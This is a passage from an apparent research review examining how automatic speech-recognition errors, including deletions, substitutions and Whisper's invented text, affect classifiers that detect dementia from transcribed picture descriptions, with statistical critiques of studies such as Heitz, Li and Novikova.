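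Balagopalan and colleagues found 18 features that followed the number of deletions more closely than the number of insertions or substitutions. Fifteen of them measured sentence structure or discourse, mostly by counting grammatical building blocks, such as how often a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase makes up a sentence. The other three measured vocabulary. Structure and discourse features made up 202 of the 300 features in these groups, so about 12 of the 18 would have been of this kind by chance, which weakens the evidence that deletions affect structure and discourse more than vocabulary.

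The evidence that the classifier relies on structure is also weak. Balagopalan and colleagues estimated each feature's importance from how much the network's error changes when the feature's value changes slightly. Among the ten most important features, importance averaged 0.94 for healthy speakers and 0.95 for patients on structure and discourse features, and 0.91 and 0.92 on vocabulary features. Such a small gap can't explain much of the difference between deletions and substitutions.

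The F1 losses are better evidence. A substitution usually removes the original word just as a deletion does, yet substitutions lower F1 much less. Lost words alone therefore can't explain the result, and something that substitutions preserve, such as length or sentence structure, probably matters. A researcher could test which by deleting words, restoring only the structural features to their original values, and measuring how much of the accuracy returns.

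Deletions also harmed classification the most on the second dataset, Healthy Aging, which has picture descriptions from 97 people over 50 without a diagnosis. Balagopalan and colleagues labelled them healthy or MCI by their scores on a short cognitive test. Of the 39 features most closely associated with deletions, 31 measured structure or discourse.

### Vocabulary changes more, but structure may matter more

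*Lexical Features Are More Vulnerable, Syntactic Features Have More Predictive Power* (Novikova, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2019), a companion study, seems at first to contradict this. It deleted 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the words from the same Pitt transcripts, from 674 speech samples by people with and without aphasia (language loss from brain damage), and from 500 film reviews. Its vocabulary features included the number of different words and the predictability of the next word, and its structural features included clause length and clauses per sentence.

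Each feature's change was measured in standard deviations of its values in the original texts, then averaged separately for vocabulary and structural features. In the Pitt transcripts, deleting 20% of the words changed vocabulary features by 0.35 standard deviations and structural features by 0.30. Deleting 80% changed them by 1.85 and 1.31. The gap between the two groups was wider in the film reviews. In the aphasia samples, structural features changed slightly more at 20%, the two groups changed equally at 40%, and vocabulary features changed more only above 40%.

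Balagopalan and colleagues found structural features especially vulnerable to deletions, while Novikova and colleagues found them more robust than vocabulary features. Both findings can be true because Balagopalan and colleagues looked for features that respond differently to deletions and substitutions, whereas Novikova and colleagues tested only deletions. Suppose a vocabulary feature changes by 0.8 under deletions and 0.7 under substitutions, while a structural feature changes by 0.6 and 0.1. The vocabulary feature changes more under deletions, but the structural feature shows a larger difference between deletions and substitutions.

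The claim that structural features predict better is harder to defend. Novikova and colleagues fitted this equation to the loss of F1 at the four deletion levels:

change in F1 = α × structural change + β × vocabulary change

For the Pitt transcripts, α was between 1.80 and 1.98 times β across the four classifiers, and they concluded that structural features were about twice as important. But each fit estimates two numbers from four data points, and the two kinds of change increase almost together, so the fit hardly separates their effects. A small difference in F1 at one level could change the ratio considerably. They also ranked features by how clearly each differed between the two classes in the original texts. Vocabulary features took most of the top places, which suggests that vocabulary matters more than structure.

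Novikova and colleagues also describe two healthy speakers whose label flipped to Alzheimer's disease when words were deleted. The first was still classified correctly with 20% and 40% of the words deleted and flipped at 60%, even though a vocabulary measure had already dropped by half at 20%. The second flipped at 20%, when the number of clauses per sentence had risen only from 1.10 to 1.22. Deletions changed many features at once, and the second speaker may have been closer to the classifier's decision boundary to begin with, so the examples can't establish the researchers' suggestion that small structural changes have large effects. They also repeated the whole cross-validation at each deletion level, so retraining may have contributed to the flips.

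The two studies share three authors and the Pitt recordings, so they don't independently confirm each other. Together they make it likely that random deletions harm this type of classifier more than the other errors do, but the reason remains uncertain.

### How real errors differ from random ones

Random deletion is equally likely to remove any word, but speech recognisers tend to fail in particular places. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, examined 1,341 errors that a version of Whisper made on recordings of 13 young British men in conversation. It skipped eleven seconds of speech, around 50 words, in one place and several shorter runs of words elsewhere. About 30% of the deletions occurred where the speaker hesitated, repeated himself or broke off.

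Because of this clustering, random deletion probably exaggerates the damage to sentence structure. If a program deletes 40% of words at random, a six-word clause has about a 5% chance of surviving intact (0.6⁶). If a recogniser instead skips 40 consecutive words out of 100, nearly all the clauses in the other 60 remain intact. But one long gap can remove every mention of the sink, while scattered deletions would often leave at least one.

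Recognisers also delete some types of word more often than others. Pronouns made up 27% of the deletions that Harrington and colleagues found. If a patient's transcript has 100 words, including 14 pronouns, and a recogniser deletes ten words, three of them pronouns, the share of pronouns falls from 14% to about 12%. That is close to the 11.4% that Avetisyan and Kumar found in healthy speakers. An experiment that deletes words at random would not reproduce this drop, because the share would stay at about 14% on average.

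Some real insertions repaired the speaker's grammar, as when "for long time" became "for a long time". In a patient's transcript, a repair like that could hide evidence of dementia. Nearly a third of the real substitutions did not sound like the original word, so experiments that replace words with sound-alikes imitate only some of them.

How much of the damage deletions cause depends on the mix of error types. In Harrington and colleagues' study, 59% of errors were substitutions, 37% deletions and 4% insertions, though they counted some misheard phrases as single substitutions. If the simulated losses at 40% errors grew in proportion to the number of errors and could be added together, deletions would cause only about half the damage with this mix, and about 70% with the mix that Balagopalan and colleagues found in the Pitt patients' transcripts (57% deletions and 39% substitutions). Balagopalan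 and colleagues' advice to adjust recognisers so that they delete fewer words, even if they insert more, may therefore suit some recognisers better than others.

Simulated errors can match the overall rate of real ones but have a different mix of error types. In *Investigation of Error Simulation Techniques for Learning Dialog Policies* (2019), researchers added background noise to recordings of people talking to a film chatbot until the word error rate was close to the real one. Deletions made up 58% of the simulated errors, but substitutions were the most common real error, at 48%. Altering the text directly matched the real errors more closely.

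Real errors also depend on who is speaking. In *The PARLO Dementia Corpus*, Braun, Witzl and colleagues (2026) tested speech recognisers on picture descriptions by German speakers. Whisper's average word error rate was 7.6% for healthy people, 10.5% for people with MCI and 18.5% for people with dementia, and the error rates of two other recognisers rose in the same order. Whisper's rates are all well below the 40% at which Balagopalan and colleagues reported their main losses.

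*Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 83 older adults reading the same voice commands, so differences in what people chose to say couldn't explain the transcription errors. After adjustment for age and other characteristics, word error rates were about 14 percentage points higher for people with dementia than for healthy people, but no higher for people with MCI. The gap was smaller with the larger of two Whisper models. Loudness, voice quality and pauses helped predict the errors. *WhisperD* (2025) describes extreme cases in which Whisper returned no text for very quiet speakers with dementia, or invented words when it failed to recognise what they said.

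A simulation that gives everyone the same error rate can't show whether the difference in error rates between patients and healthy people helps or harms a classifier.

Real recognition errors may reverse the ranking of vulnerable features. *Automated analysis of spoken language differentiates multiple system atrophy from Parkinson's disease* compared features from automatic and manual transcripts of patients' speech. Correlations between the two were above 0.79 for measures of word types and phrase patterns, but only 0.60 for sentence length. Mistaking "an" for "and" adds an error without changing the share of function words. Sentence boundaries are harder to get right because the recogniser has to predict where they fall. Novikova and colleagues' examples kept the full stops from the manual transcripts however many words were missing, which protected the structural features from this problem.

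### Noise levels in newer language models

Researchers outside dementia screening have moved towards degrading the audio and letting a speech recogniser make its own errors. In *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks*, Shapira, Chazan and Cohen (2025) turned transcripts of meetings and interviews into artificial speech, added echo and increasing levels of office noise, and transcribed the result with Whisper. Four language models then summarised the new transcripts, answered questions about them, or labelled utterances by type, such as statement or question.

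For each model and task, Shapira and colleagues looked for the lowest word error rate at which performance was significantly worse than on the clean transcript. In summarisation this was typically about 20%, with a range from 7% to 30%. This figure can't be used as a safe limit for dementia screening, because it depends on the task and the amount of test data. With a small test set, such as 48 people in a dementia study, even a large loss is hard to detect. In the utterance-labelling task, performance seemed to hold up at very high error rates, partly because the results were so uncertain.

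They also corrected one type of word at a time to see which errors mattered. For summaries and answers, correcting names and other nouns improved results more, relative to the amount of correction, than correcting verbs or adverbs. For labelling utterances, however, correcting function words and other words outside the main content classes often helped more than correcting nouns. The most harmful type of error therefore depends on what the system does with the text. For example, an error in a verb that a summary doesn't need may still change the number of clauses a feature-based classifier counts.

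No study appears to have directly repeated the three-way comparison on fine-tuned BERT. In *Robustness and Sensitivity of BERT Models Predicting Alzheimer's Disease from Text*, Novikova (2021) replaced up to 40% of the words in the ADReSS test transcripts. F1 fell by only about 1% when the replacements were words used in similar contexts, but by 4% to 8% when they were dictionary synonyms. The study didn't test random deletions or sound-alike substitutions. Kang and colleagues compared the effects of removing and substituting words on BERT embeddings. For the speaker they show in detail, substitutions scattered the embedding more widely, probably because the replacement words were drawn at random.

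The structural explanation may not apply to BERT. *Beyond surface form* used language models to change the wording and sentence structure of transcripts while keeping the meaning, and BERT classifiers performed almost as well on the new versions, sometimes slightly better. But those versions were fluent, unlike a transcript with 40% of its words missing. Deletions could still harm BERT by removing meaning or by producing text unlike anything in its training data.

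## Real speech recognisers: when their errors hurt and when they seem to help

Two studies ran real speech recognisers on the ADReSS recordings and came to opposite conclusions. Heitz, Schneider and Langer (2024), in *The Influence of Automatic Speech Recognition on Linguistic Features*, found that classification got worse with every recogniser they tried. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Useful Blunders*, found that it could improve, even with a word error rate of 36%. Both studies removed the examiner's speech and used matched training, in which the training and test transcripts contain the same kinds of errors.

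### Losses with three recognisers

Heitz and colleagues transcribed all 156 recordings with Whisper, Google's commercial "Chirp" model, and wav2vec2, an open recogniser from Facebook's research laboratory. They trained two classifiers on each set of transcripts and on the manual ones. The first averaged the scores of eight fine-tuned copies of BERT to reduce the effect of the random seed. The second was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and it used 40 hand-built features such as the share of pronouns. They trained on nine tenths of the people, tested on the rest, and rotated until everyone had been classified. They repeated this procedure ten times.

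| Transcripts | Median WER | BERT: AUC | BERT: accuracy | Random forest: AUC | Random forest: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | – | 0.899 | 83.7% | 0.888 | 82.1% |
| Google | 37% | 0.837 | 75.2% | 0.865 | 79.2% |
| wav2vec2 | 54% | 0.819 | 74.7% | 0.860 | 77.3% |
| Whisper | 35% | 0.801 | 75.6% | 0.848 | 78.5% |

BERT labelled about 131 of the 156 people correctly on manual transcripts and 117 or 118 on automatic ones. The random forest labelled only four to eight fewer people correctly on automatic transcripts. BERT's AUC also worsened. When a patient was paired with a healthy person, BERT scored the patient as less likely to have dementia in about 10 of every 100 pairs on manual transcripts and in 20 of every 100 on Whisper's.

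Of the three recognisers, Whisper had the lowest word error rate and also the lowest AUC with both classifiers. Its accuracy with BERT was the highest, though the difference amounted to less than one correctly classified person, so the ranking depends partly on the measure.

The differences between recognisers are less certain than the paper's significance tests suggest. Those tests compare ten training runs with ten others on the same 156 people. They show that the gaps didn't come from random choices in training, but not that the gaps would reappear with other speakers. With 78 people in each group, an AUC of 0.85 has a 95% margin of error of roughly ±0.06. Comparing recognisers on the same people is more precise, but Google's lead of 0.036 over Whisper with BERT could still be chance. BERT's losses of 0.06 to 0.10 against manual transcripts are harder to attribute to chance.

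Heitz and colleagues suggest that BERT lost more than the random forest because recognition errors make a text shorter and less coherent, and so less like the text BERT was originally trained on. Another possible reason is that they chose BERT's training settings by testing on manual transcripts, which gave the manual version an advantage, whereas the random forest mostly used default settings.

An earlier study also found a large loss. Mittal, Sahoo and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Modal Detection of Alzheimer's Disease from Speech and Text*, transcribed 477 recordings from the larger Pitt corpus with Amazon's recogniser. They helped the recogniser by giving it a list of the 100 most common words in the manual transcripts. Their text classifier's accuracy still fell from 83.4% on the manual transcripts to 75.5% on Amazon's, or about 38 fewer recordings classified correctly. Adding a classifier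 that used the sound raised accuracy only from 75.5% to 78.8%.

### Which features change

To see what recognition did to the 40 features, Heitz and colleagues compared each feature's value on a person's manual transcript with its value on the recognised one:

d = (manual value − recognised value) / ((manual value + recognised value) / 2)

They averaged the absolute value of d over all people and recognisers. An average of zero means recognition left the feature unchanged. If a speaker's sentences average 10 words in the manual transcript and 15 in the recognised one, d is −5/12.5, or −0.4, which counts as 0.4 in the average.

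The least stable feature was the Flesch–Kincaid grade, a readability score that rises with the length of sentences and words. Recognisers put sentence boundaries in different places from human transcribers, and wav2vec2 outputs none, so a whole description counts as one sentence in its transcripts. The number of sentence fragments and the share of words missing from a dictionary were also unstable. Average word length and two measures of vocabulary variety changed least.

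This measure exaggerates the instability of rare features. If the number of sentence fragments goes from 0 to 1, d has an absolute value of 2, the maximum. If a count goes from 10 to 11, the value is only about 0.1.

Unstable features were no less useful for classification. The Flesch–Kincaid grade still helped separate patients from healthy people, because recognition raised it for nearly everyone. Suppose healthy speakers typically score 6 on manual transcripts and patients score 4, and recognition adds 5 to both. The groups are still two points apart, but a cut-off of 5 learned from manual transcripts would classify everyone as healthy. Matched training lets the classifier learn a new cut-off of 10. It can't restore words that the recogniser dropped, which may be why the random forest still lost some accuracy.

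Patients' word error rates were also about 12 percentage points higher than those of healthy people (95% confidence interval 5 to 19), after adjustment for age, gender and the recogniser. Age and gender had no clear effect. Error rates varied much more within each group than between the groups, and some transcripts were almost perfect while others lacked large parts of the description.

The old recordings probably explain much of this spread. Some speakers sat far from the microphone, and Heitz and colleagues found that the noise reduction applied to the ADReSS audio had removed some of the speech. On the newer German recordings that Braun and colleagues made with iPads, Whisper's average word error rate for picture descriptions was 12.1%. The language and the way of counting errors differ too, but a clinic with good microphones would probably see an error rate below 35%.

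### A higher score from imperfect transcripts

Li and colleagues compared 20 ways of producing transcripts. They used four versions of wav2vec2 and a similar recogniser called HuBERT, each with and without extra training on picture descriptions from the Wisconsin Longitudinal Study. They ran each of these with two methods of decoding, the step that turns a recogniser's output into words.

Both recognisers calculate how likely each letter is in each short slice of sound. Best-path decoding takes the most likely letter every time, which can produce non-words such as "dishe". Beam search keeps several candidate sequences, and here a small language model helped choose between them. Li and colleagues built that model from picture descriptions by another 1,182 people in the Wisconsin study, so it favoured phrases people use to describe this picture.

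For each version, they fine-tuned BERT on the recognised transcripts of the 108 training speakers and tested it on those of the 48 test speakers. They trained and tested 100 times and averaged the results. The baseline, using manual transcripts, was an accuracy of 82.6% and an AUC of 0.873.

| Recogniser | Extra training | Decoding | WER | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec2, smallest version | No | Best path | 55.9% | About 2 points below manual |
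| wav2vec2, large | Yes | Best path | 42.7% | 86.3%, AUC 0.882 |
| wav2vec2, large | Yes | Beam search | 36.1% | 86.7%, AUC 0.903 |
| wav2vec2, self-trained version | Yes | Beam search | 31.0% | Below manual |
| HuBERT | Yes | Beam search | 28.5% | About 4 points above the first row |

Here too, more recognition errors didn't always mean lower classification accuracy. The worst recogniser gave nearly the same accuracy as manual transcripts, and the one with a word error rate of 31.0% gave a lower accuracy than the one with 36.1%. An earlier study by the same group, which trained BERT on manual transcripts and changed only the test transcripts, found the same.

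### How an error can be evidence

A transcript with errors could be better evidence than a correct one. A manual transcript records which words the person said, but usually not how quietly or unclearly they said them. If quiet or slurred speech causes particular errors, those errors add some of this missing information to the text.

For example, suppose a recogniser writes stray letters in 60% of patients' transcripts and 30% of healthy people's. If someone's words alone leave the classifier at even odds, stray letters would raise the odds to 2 to 1, or a 67% chance that the person is a patient. The classifier can learn this link with diagnosis only if its training transcripts contain stray letters, as they do in matched training but not in training on manual transcripts.

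Li and colleagues found signs of this effect using SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into contributions from each part of the text. When the recogniser wrote nothing or only single letters, such as "i" or "a", the score often moved towards dementia. Non-words and misspelled words had the same effect. The picture's contents still mattered. In the most accurate classifier, phrases about the sink overflowing counted more strongly towards "healthy" than any other item on the list of information units.

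The researchers listened to the recordings that produced the single letters and found most of them nearly inaudible, with very quiet speech and a lot of noise. Patients may speak more quietly or turn away from the microphone because of their illness, in which case poor audio is a real clue. But the poor audio could also come from the room or the equipment. A classifier that had learned to treat unclear audio as a sign of dementia might label a healthy person impaired because the microphone was too far away, and it might lose some of its accuracy in a clinic with better equipment.

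### A gain of about two people

The improvement from 82.6% to 86.7% is about two people out of 48. Li and colleagues took the lower figure from *To BERT or Not To BERT* (Balagopalan, Eyre and colleagues, 2020). That paper reports 83.3%, or 40 people, from a majority vote over three training runs. Compared with 83.3%, the gain is 3.4 points, or about 1.6 people.

The comparison is therefore between an average of 100 runs and a single vote, so the two sides differ in more than their transcripts. Liu, Feng and colleagues, who used the same 48 test speakers, found that the number of people classified correctly typically varied by one or two between random seeds, which is about the size of the gain.

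Li and colleagues' confidence intervals describe variation between the 100 training runs, so more runs would narrow them without adding any speakers. An ordinary 95% interval for 42 correct out of 48 is about 75% to 94%, which easily includes the manual result. They also chose the best of 20 versions by its result on the test set, which tends to overstate how well that version would do on new people. Most of the other versions also beat the manual figure, so this selection can't explain the whole difference. But all the versions were tested on the same 48 people and compared with the same borrowed figure, so they don't independently confirm the result.

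Heitz and colleagues trained and tested on manual and recognised transcripts in the same way, with over three times as many test speakers, so their result is the better estimate of the effect of replacing a human transcriber with a recogniser. They didn't adapt their recognisers, though, so their result doesn't rule out a gain with the ones that Li and colleagues adapted to picture descriptions. Even with unadapted wav2vec2, at a word error rate of about 55%, BERT's accuracy fell by 9 points in one study and by 2 in the other. To settle the matter, someone would need to run BERT on manual transcripts with the same settings, number of seeds and voting as on the recognised ones.

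### One patient and two decodings

Li and colleagues looked closely at three of the test speakers. One was a patient with an MMSE score of 10 out of 30, whom BERT had labelled healthy on the manual transcript. When HuBERT used best-path decoding, BERT gave this patient a dementia score of 0.505, just enough for the correct label. Beam search with the language model reduced HuBERT's overall word error rate from 41.5% to 31.8%, but the patient's score fell to 0.026 and BERT again labelled the patient healthy.

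The first score was only 0.005 above the threshold, so almost any change could have flipped the label. The size of the fall is more worrying. The total z, which is converted to a score between 0 and 1, fell from about 0.02 to −3.6. A clinic that sent borderline cases to a specialist would have referred the speaker on the first score but not on the second.

Li and colleagues attribute the fall to context that the language model added. The new transcript was still badly broken, but it had recognisable phrases about the sink running over and the window. Phrases like these generally counted towards "healthy". A language model built from other people's descriptions may have made the patient's speech look more normal than it was.

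However, they had also trained a new classifier for the new transcripts, so the fall in score could have come from the new text, the retraining or both. Scoring both transcripts with both classifiers would separate the effects. If the first classifier also gave the new transcript a score near 0.03, the change in text would explain the fall. If it gave 0.45, most of the fall would have come from retraining.

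A healthy speaker with the maximum MMSE score of 30 had the opposite problem. Extra training on picture descriptions lowered HuBERT's word error rate with best-path decoding from 41.5% to 33.2%, but the classifier then labelled this speaker impaired. These examples were selected, so they can't show how often better recognition makes a correct label wrong.

### Whisper base and Whisper small

Samanta found that a better recogniser gave better classification, which is the more intuitive result. Samanta transcribed the 166 ADReSSo training recordings with two sizes of Whisper, base and small (the larger of the two), and trained word-counting classifiers on each set of transcripts. Using small instead of base raised balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, from 73.5% to 78.5% with a linear SVM and from 74.9% to 77.6% with logistic regression. These gains are equivalent to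 classifying about eight and four more people correctly, respectively.

Samanta divided the people into five parts and trained on four and tested on the fifth, rotating until each part had been tested once. Repeating this five times with new divisions gave 25 differences between base and small. A paired t-test on these differences gave t = 3.88 (p = 0.0007) for the SVM and t = 2.45 (p = 0.022) for logistic regression.

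The test assumes that the 25 results are independent, but they all came from the same 166 people. Any two training sets within a repetition share three quarters of their members, and each person is in a test set five times across the five repetitions. Running 100 repetitions on the same people, with a similar average difference, would give a t of about 17.

Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio proposed a correction for this overlap. With an average difference d̄, a standard deviation s and n test results, the ordinary formula is

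t = d̄ / (s × √(1/n))

The correction adds the ratio of test people to training people:

t = d̄ / (s × √(1/n + test/train))

Here 1/n is 1/25 and the ratio is 1/4, so the term under the root rises from 0.04 to 0.29. For the SVM, d̄ is 0.0497 and s is about 0.064, so t falls from 3.88 to about 1.4 (p ≈ 0.16). For logistic regression, t falls from 2.45 to 0.9. The corrected 95% interval for the SVM's gain runs from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 12. A real improvement is still plausible, but these data are only weak evidence for it.

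The experiment also can't show that a lower word error rate caused the improvement. Samanta didn't measure word error rate, and ADReSSo has no manual transcripts to measure it against. The larger model probably made fewer errors, but it may also have differed in how it handled fillers or the examiner's words, which seem to be in these transcripts.

### Text that nobody spoke

Some recognisers write words or whole sentences that don't correspond to anything in the recording, which researchers call hallucination. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes a recording in which a speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper transcribed this with small mistakes and then added "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." When the researchers ran the same recording again a month later, Whisper added a different made-up sentence.

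Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, explains why Whisper invents text during silences. Whisper produces text one piece at a time, using both the sound and the words it has already written. Clear sound largely determines the next word, but during a silence the model falls back on what usually comes next in its training text. It should stop writing at that point, but it does so badly. Models such as wav2vec2, which choose letters for each slice of sound, are more likely to write stray letters than fluent sentences during a silence.

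Whisper was more likely to invent text when more of a recording was silent, which matters for dementia screening because patients often pause for a long time while looking for a word. Koenecke and colleagues tested the version of Whisper that OpenAI offered online in spring 2023 on 13,140 short recordings of people with and without aphasia. Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the aphasia recordings and 1.2% of the others. Silence or very weak sound took up 41% of the time in the aphasia recordings and 15% in the others. In their regression, increasing this share from 15% to 41% raises the odds of invented text by about 28%, with the other characteristics held constant.

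If a picture description consisted of ten such segments, each with an independent 1.7% risk of invented text, the chance of at least one invention would be about 16%. The true rate per segment in 2023 was probably higher, because Koenecke and colleagues looked for segments where two runs gave different text and missed any invention that was identical in both. OpenAI's service had improved by December 2023, when only 12 of the 187 affected recordings still produced invented text, nine of them from speakers with aphasia.

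More recent figures are much higher, but they come from deliberately difficult audio.

| Work | Recogniser | Audio | Share with invented text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zolkepli | Whisper large-v3 | 42 clips of quiet room noise | 61.9% |
| Zolkepli | Whisper large-v3 | 1,168 clips of non-speech sounds | 89.9% |
| Aparin and colleagues | Whisper large-v3 | Non-speech sounds | 86.9% |
| Aparin and colleagues | Whisper small | Non-speech sounds | 72.6% |
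| Barański and colleagues | Seven recognisers | 3,611 difficult clips of speech | 21% to 44% |

Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* that the larger Whisper model invented text more often, which is a reason not to choose a recogniser by size alone. The rates also depend on what counts as invented text. Zolkepli counted only output that contained words. If a single full stop had counted too, Whisper large-v3 would have failed on every clip without speech.

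Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026), in *HALAS*, provide the best evidence on real speech. They ran seven recognisers on business calls, selected the clips on which the recognisers disagreed most, and had people mark any text that didn't match the sound. All seven recognisers invented text, including three made by NVIDIA. Koenecke and colleagues had found no invented text from five other companies' services and thought the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they compared the services on recordings chosen because OpenAI's Whisper had failed on them, so the comparison couldn't reveal whether the other services failed on different recordings.

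Most of the phrases that the recogniser invented in Barański and colleagues' data were short and ordinary, such as "okay", "yeah" and "thank you". These may affect a dementia classifier more than a strange sentence about a mixing bowl. In Samanta's logistic regression, "okay" had the second-highest weight towards Alzheimer's disease, so if a recogniser filled a healthy person's pause with "okay", that person's Alzheimer's score would rise. Neither study measured how many dementia labels change because of invented phrases.

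*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) found that invented text was noticeably more common in files longer than 30 seconds, and that changing Whisper's settings helped only a little. A description of 100 words, about the average for patients in ADReSS, usually takes more than 30 seconds. Li and colleagues avoided most of the problem by cutting the audio into single utterances, using times that human transcribers had marked, which an automatic screening tool wouldn't have.

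Training a recogniser to write nothing when there is no speech can also make it omit real speech. Zolkepli tested a Malaysian version of Whisper trained partly on recordings without speech. It wrote words on only 16.7% of silent clips, but it recovered 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for standard Whisper large-v3. It also returned nothing for 58% of clips with repeated words. Repetition is a sign of dementia, so this fix could delete evidence of it. A better version was trained on both audio without speech and computer-generated speech containing commonly invented phrases. It reduced invented text on silent clips to 2.4% and recovered 82.7% of spoken phrases.

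*CrisperWhisper* (2024) describes a version of Whisper designed to transcribe every filler and repetition. This version produced none of the harmful made-up text on the recordings that Koenecke and colleagues had identified, though it repeated itself in a loop on ten of them. Barański and colleagues later compared seven recognisers and found that it made up text least often, but still did so in 21% of the difficult clips.

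General audio-language models accept written instructions as well as sound, and those instructions can introduce errors. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) tested them on dysarthria, speech that is unclear because of poor muscle control. Telling a model about the speaker's condition sometimes made it write repetitions that matched the description but not the recording. With one model, Voxtral-Small, the share of outputs with a word error rate above 100% rose from 2.6% to 8.3%. If a screening tool told its recogniser to expect dementia, the recogniser could similarly add signs of dementia that were not in the speech.

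### Why the word error rate is a poor guide

The word error rate counts every wrong word equally, so a transcript with a low rate can still contain a sentence that the person never said. Barański and colleagues found invented text in transcripts with word error rates as low as 6.25%, and the rates of transcripts with and without it overlapped widely.

Two sets of transcripts with equal word error rates can also differ in how useful they are. Braun and colleagues used Whisper to score two other tests automatically. People named as many animals as they could in a minute in one test and 15 pictured objects in the other. Whisper's word error rate was almost the same on both, at 17.7% for the animals and 17.6% for the objects. But the automatic scores correlated with scores from manual transcripts at 0.99 for the animals and 0.92 for the objects. The animal score counts different animal names,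 so errors in other words don't affect it.

Researchers also count errors differently. Braun and colleagues standardised punctuation, numbers and fillers such as "äh" before calculating word error rates. Heitz and colleagues kept fillers in the manual transcripts. A recogniser that leaves out every "um" could therefore look better in one study than in the other. *WhisperD* treated fillers as words to recognise and trained Whisper on dementia speech, reaching a word error rate of 24%. That rate is not directly comparable with one that ignores fillers, and the transcripts may be more useful.

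Heitz and colleagues suspect that Whisper's AUC was low because its built-in language model tidies up hesitations, repetitions and odd expressions, which makes the text look more accurate but removes signs of dementia. They suggest that wav2vec2 keeps more of what the person said, although it misspells words. They didn't test this explanation, and Whisper's AUC was only 0.01 to 0.02 below wav2vec2's. Li and colleagues' best classifier used transcripts that a language model had helped to produce, which also suggests that language models don't always make classifiers worse.

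An average error rate also doesn't show how errors are split between patients and healthy people. Two recognisers could both get 20% of words wrong on average, one with 20% for every speaker and the other with 10% for healthy people and 30% for patients. A classifier trained and tested on the second recogniser's transcripts could use the errors as evidence of dementia and do better than one trained and tested on the first's. It would lose that evidence on transcripts from a third recogniser with equal error rates for both groups, even if the third made fewer errors overall.

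Matched training therefore ties a classifier to one version of a recogniser. An online service can change without the clinic doing anything. OpenAI's changed in late 2023, and most of the invented text that Koenecke and colleagues had recorded disappeared. The new transcripts were closer to what people had said, but a classifier trained on the old ones could still have labelled some of the same patients differently.

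## Rewording a transcript and removing its content

A speech recogniser both changes the words of a transcript and loses some of its content. Researchers can study these effects separately by editing manual transcripts. Novikova tested fine-tuned BERT this way and concluded that it handles rewording well but isn't sensitive enough to lost content. Both conclusions look doubtful when the percentages are converted to numbers of people.

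Novikova trained BERT once, on the manual transcripts of the ADReSS training speakers, and edited only the 48 test transcripts, so any change in a prediction comes from the edits. Some edits replaced between 10% and 90% of the words with either synonyms from WordNet, an electronic dictionary, or the closest words in word2vec, a model that groups words used in similar contexts. Another edit machine-translated the transcripts into German and back. Another removed every "um" and "uh", and the rest deleted information units, either all of them or only the people, places, objects or actions.

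### Ten flips behind a small loss of accuracy

Each of the two groups has 24 people, so the published rates convert exactly to numbers of people. The last column gives the smallest number of flips that could produce the totals.

| Edit | Patients labelled impaired | Healthy people labelled healthy | Correct, out of 48 | Fewest possible flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 21 | 40 | – |
| Objects deleted | 22 | 14 | 36 | 10 |
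| Actions deleted | 22 | 15 | 37 | 9 |
| All units deleted | 23 | 16 | 39 | 9 |
| Places deleted | 20 | 17 | 37 | 5 |
| People deleted | 19 | 19 | 38 | 2 |
| 10% of words replaced with synonyms | 21 | 16 | 37 | 7 |
| 10% replaced with similar words | 21 | 19 | 40 | 4 |
| Translated into German and back | 18 | 18 | 36 | 4 |

Deleting the objects had the largest effect. BERT labelled three more patients and seven more healthy people as impaired, so at least ten labels flipped, or 21% of the group. The true number could be as high as 20, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the totals.

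Novikova judged these changes by accuracy and F1, and found no significant difference with McNemar's test. If removing the objects flipped exactly ten labels, seven became wrong and three became right, which gives an exact p-value of 0.34. With ten flips, a loss of accuracy would be significant at the 0.05 level only if at least nine labels became wrong, a net loss of at least eight people or 17 percentage points. A non-significant result on 48 people therefore doesn't rule out a large loss of accuracy, or an even larger number of flips.

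The direction of the flips is clearer evidence than accuracy. If ten labels flipped, all ten changed to "impaired", which has an exact p-value of 0.002. If 20 flipped, 15 changed to "impaired" and five to "healthy", which has a p-value of 0.04. Novikova tried 25 edits, so a single result at 0.04 would be weak evidence. But each of the five deletions of information units increased the number of "impaired" labels, from 22 with the original text to between 24 and 32.

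This is roughly what a responsive classifier should do. Deleting the objects also corrected the labels of some patients whom BERT had missed, which kept accuracy up. With all units deleted, F1 rose from 0.83 to 0.84 because sensitivity reached 23 out of 24. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of responsiveness here. If BERT relied only on information units, deleting them all should make it label every speaker as impaired, and accuracy would fall to 50%.

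By that standard, Novikova's second conclusion is partly right. BERT still labelled 16 of the 24 healthy people healthy after every listed unit was deleted, so it must also use other evidence, such as grammar, length or words not on the list. It mislabelled two more healthy people when only the objects were deleted than when every listed unit was. A classifier that simply added up the missing content would have mislabelled at least as many people after the larger deletion. But two people is a small difference, and Novikova tested only one trained model, so the result may be due to chance.

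Novikova also measured how far each edit moved BERT's representations of the transcripts, using the earth mover's distance, the smallest total movement that would turn one set of points into another. Translating the transcripts into German and back moved the representations by 6.02 and changed at least four labels. Deleting the objects moved them by 2.45 and changed at least ten labels, and deleting the places moved them by 0.77 and changed at least five. Distance alone is a poor guide to how many labels change, because the direction of the movement and how close each transcript was to the classifier's decision boundary also matter.

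### Synonyms at every level from 10% to 90%

Replacing 10% of the words with synonyms flipped at least seven labels, two for patients and five for healthy people, and all the net changes were again towards "impaired". Deleting every information unit flipped at least nine. The classifier is hard to call robust when a few synonyms affect its labels almost as much as the loss of all listed content.

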